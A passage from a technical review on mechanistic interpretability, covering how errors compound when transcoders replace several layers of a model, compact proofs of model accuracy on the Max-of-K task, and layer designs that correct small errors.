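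In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when they replaced the residual stream at four depths of Pythia 1.4B with reconstructions from sparse dictionaries. Replacing all four together raised the loss by much less than the sum of the four separate rises, especially when few features were active. Each dictionary reconstructs the whole stream, most of which comes from earlier layers, so a later dictionary may lose information that an earlier one has already lost. The result therefore isn't good evidence that later layers repair errors. Transcoders replace only what each MLP adds, so their errors probably overlap less.

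The effect also depends on which layers researchers replace and which outputs they examine. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* found that an image classifier stayed close to its original accuracy when transcoders replaced only late layers, but was less accurate when they replaced all the layers at every position. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs that it studied in the image generator FLUX.1. Over 512 prompts, the pictures kept their composition, object placement and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. An explanation that predicts a picture's layout may therefore fail to predict its details.

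Some higher match rates come from easier tests. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained small additions to the MLPs of an ordinary 28-layer model to reproduce a reasoning model derived from it. The modified model agreed with the reasoning model's top prediction on 86–91% of tokens and stayed coherent over thousands of tokens. But the ordinary model already agreed on 61%, partly because the test included easy tokens. The additions also had to reproduce only what the reasoning training had changed in the MLPs, which is much less than reproducing the MLPs from scratch.

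A transcoder alone is not an explanation, because someone still has to say what its features mean. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, generated written descriptions of the features in one layer's transcoder. A language model then predicted from these descriptions how active each feature would be, and its predictions replaced the real values. This raised the loss about as much as setting the transcoder's output to zero did. Better descriptions may work now, but in this experiment the written explanation failed even for a single layer, before errors could accumulate across layers.

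### Training the replacements together

*End-to-end training* can reduce the accumulated error by adjusting all the replacements together until the model's final predictions match the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with their four transcoders. When each transcoder received activity that the earlier ones had altered, the transcoders trained end to end raised the loss by as little as 0.32, compared with at least 0.56 for those trained one at a time.

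When Bushnaq and colleagues gave each of these transcoders the original model's activity, which should have made the job easier, the improvement disappeared and the loss rose by 1.6–2.2. Transcoders trained on the original activity had the reverse problem. They raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when given that activity, but by about 2.9–3.5 when they received one another's errors. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained on altered activity learn a "compensatory strategy", in which later transcoders correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Together, these transcoders can reproduce the model's output well even though each describes its own layer badly. Matching the model's output is therefore weak evidence that the separate explanations are right.

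The researchers' own method doesn't train substitutes for the model's layers. It divides the model's weights into simple matrices that add up to the originals, and about 205 of roughly 10,000 matter for any one token. During training, the method keeps the matrices that matter for an input and switches off others, in combinations chosen to do the most damage. This discourages matrices that work only by compensating for one another. The loss rose by 0.32–0.42 whether the researchers replaced one MLP layer or all four, and regardless of which activity the layers received.

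This stability came with some loss of accuracy, since the best transcoders did better under the conditions they were trained in. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces that mattered throughout the network, the network predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A longer search also found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal ruined the predictions. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) compared several ways of replacing a single weight matrix in GPT-2 small and in Qwen2.5 models. A version of this method optimized only for the final predictions gave the least accurate copy of the matrix's output.

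Poduval and colleagues tried to make separately trained replacements combine better. They fitted a linear map that predicts the residual stream at a later layer from an earlier one, and trained the later dictionary only on the part that the map didn't predict. In Pythia 1.4B, these dictionaries reconstructed 78–86% of the variance in activity, compared with 82–90% for ordinary ones. But when all four depths were replaced in a single run, the model's loss was lower with these dictionaries than with ordinary ones, provided at least 160 features were active per token. With 80 or more, the joint effect was also much closer to the sum of the separate effects. Reconstructing each layer more accurately therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the error when several layers are replaced together.

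### From explanations to proofs

Replacement experiments test an explanation only on the inputs someone tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked what an explanation can guarantee over all inputs. Running a model on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, and an explanation can shorten that proof by covering many inputs at once.

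Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task they call Max-of-K with K = 4. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer, then copies what it attends to. This mechanism allowed the researchers to write proofs of very different lengths.

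| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Check combinations of two numbers, with a more simplified account of attention | 2^21 | 31.6% |

The second proof relies on attention computing a weighted average. If the model is right on every input that combines the largest number, the last number and at most one other number from the original input, it is also right on the original input. This makes the proof about four million times shorter. The two shortest proofs also use the explanation of the head. The attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size, so a proof can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case for them.

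Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model but guaranteed less. An explanation leaves out small effects, and a proof must allow for the most harm these could do. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was better for models that fitted the explanation more closely. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest using the guarantee to measure how faithful an explanation is.

The main obstacle was that small errors combined in ways no one could describe, a problem that arises within a single layer as well as between layers. The attention scores come from several matrices multiplied together. A single strong pattern accounts for nearly all of the product, so keeping only that pattern causes little error. Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. They couldn't explain how the small remainders interact, so they had to assume in the proof that the remainders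 combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude above the actual error and guaranteed nothing about the model's accuracy.

They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If so, tests could show that the explanations of many layers combine well even if no one could prove it from the explanations. As an alternative, they mention estimating how errors typically combine and giving up the worst-case guarantee.

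Later papers extended the method to somewhat harder tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two rearrangements of the same objects. Researchers had already published two explanations of the same network that both seemed valid but contradicted each other, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations*. The 2024 paper gave a fuller explanation and used it to prove useful bounds for a large fraction of the networks it examined. Many of the networks where the proof failed did not work as the explanation described. A failed proof can therefore show that an explanation doesn't carry over to another network, even one trained on the same task.

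*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains a network with an MLP, which the Max-of-K models lacked. The network was trained on modular addition, and its MLP is explained as a form of numerical integration. One earlier analysis had left this MLP unexplained, and another had listed its results for every input without giving a shorter description.

These methods still work only on small models, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026). Researchers can also prove narrower statements. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues start from a description of what attention does on one input and certify that it holds for all inputs within a certain distance. Such a certificate may rule out that a finding was peculiar to one prompt, but it doesn't cover prompts further away.

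### Why errors might stay small

If every layer shrinks the differences in its input, errors from earlier layers shrink as later layers add new ones. With g = 0.5, the total error never exceeds 2e, however many layers the network has. The three retrofitted looped models with a spectral radius near 0.5 may come close to this, if attention and the MLPs don't enlarge the errors. A small g is especially useful in a looped model because an explanation of the shared block is likely to make the same mistake on every loop, so the errors are less likely to cancel.

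However, a useful deep network can't shrink every difference, or it would lose the differences between its inputs, as random networks in the ordered regime do. It would need to shrink errors while preserving those differences.

Engineers can build a layer that does this. Suppose a network stores yes-or-no facts as 1 and 0, and each layer adds an error of up to 0.1. Two neurons can clean up a stored number x by computing

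r(x) = ReLU(3x − 1) − ReLU(3x − 2)

This gives exactly 0 for any x up to 1/3 and exactly 1 for any x from 2/3 upwards, so 0.1 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1. If every layer starts with this step and the numbers are known to stay out of the range between 1/3 and 2/3, the error is guaranteed never to exceed 0.1 at any depth. Without that knowledge, we have to use the general bound. The function triples differences within that range, so g = 3, and the bound after 32 layers is about 9 × 10^13, which is too large to be useful.

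Electronic chips rely on the same principle. A logic gate restores slightly wrong voltages to nearly full high or low values, which is one reason engineers can explain a processor gate by gate. A construction by Adler and Shavit (2024) performs logical operations on features in superposition and can be chained to any depth without accumulating error. Avoiding the errors requires extra width, though. Shi and colleagues explain that a network that can compute every task in certain families of yes-or-no tasks must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers.

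Adler and Shavit chose their weights by hand, so their result shows that such networks are possible but not that training produces them. Gross and colleagues mention work by Hänni and others that found error correction in untrained networks, so random weights can apparently correct some errors too.

The evidence from trained language models is mixed. Self-repair usually offsets only part of the damage from removing a component. When Andric changed one MLP in TinyLlama, the effect grew through the later layers. That change was large and deliberate, and the smaller errors of a good explanation might behave differently. Researchers could test this by adding a transcoder's error to the original model at one layer and measuring its size at every later layer. Repeating the test with a random vector of equal size would show whether the model reduces some kinds of error more than others.

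*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) suggests designing models so that people can check explanations of their circuits. The researchers first tried to find suitable circuits in existing models. When this failed, they built circuits they could verify.
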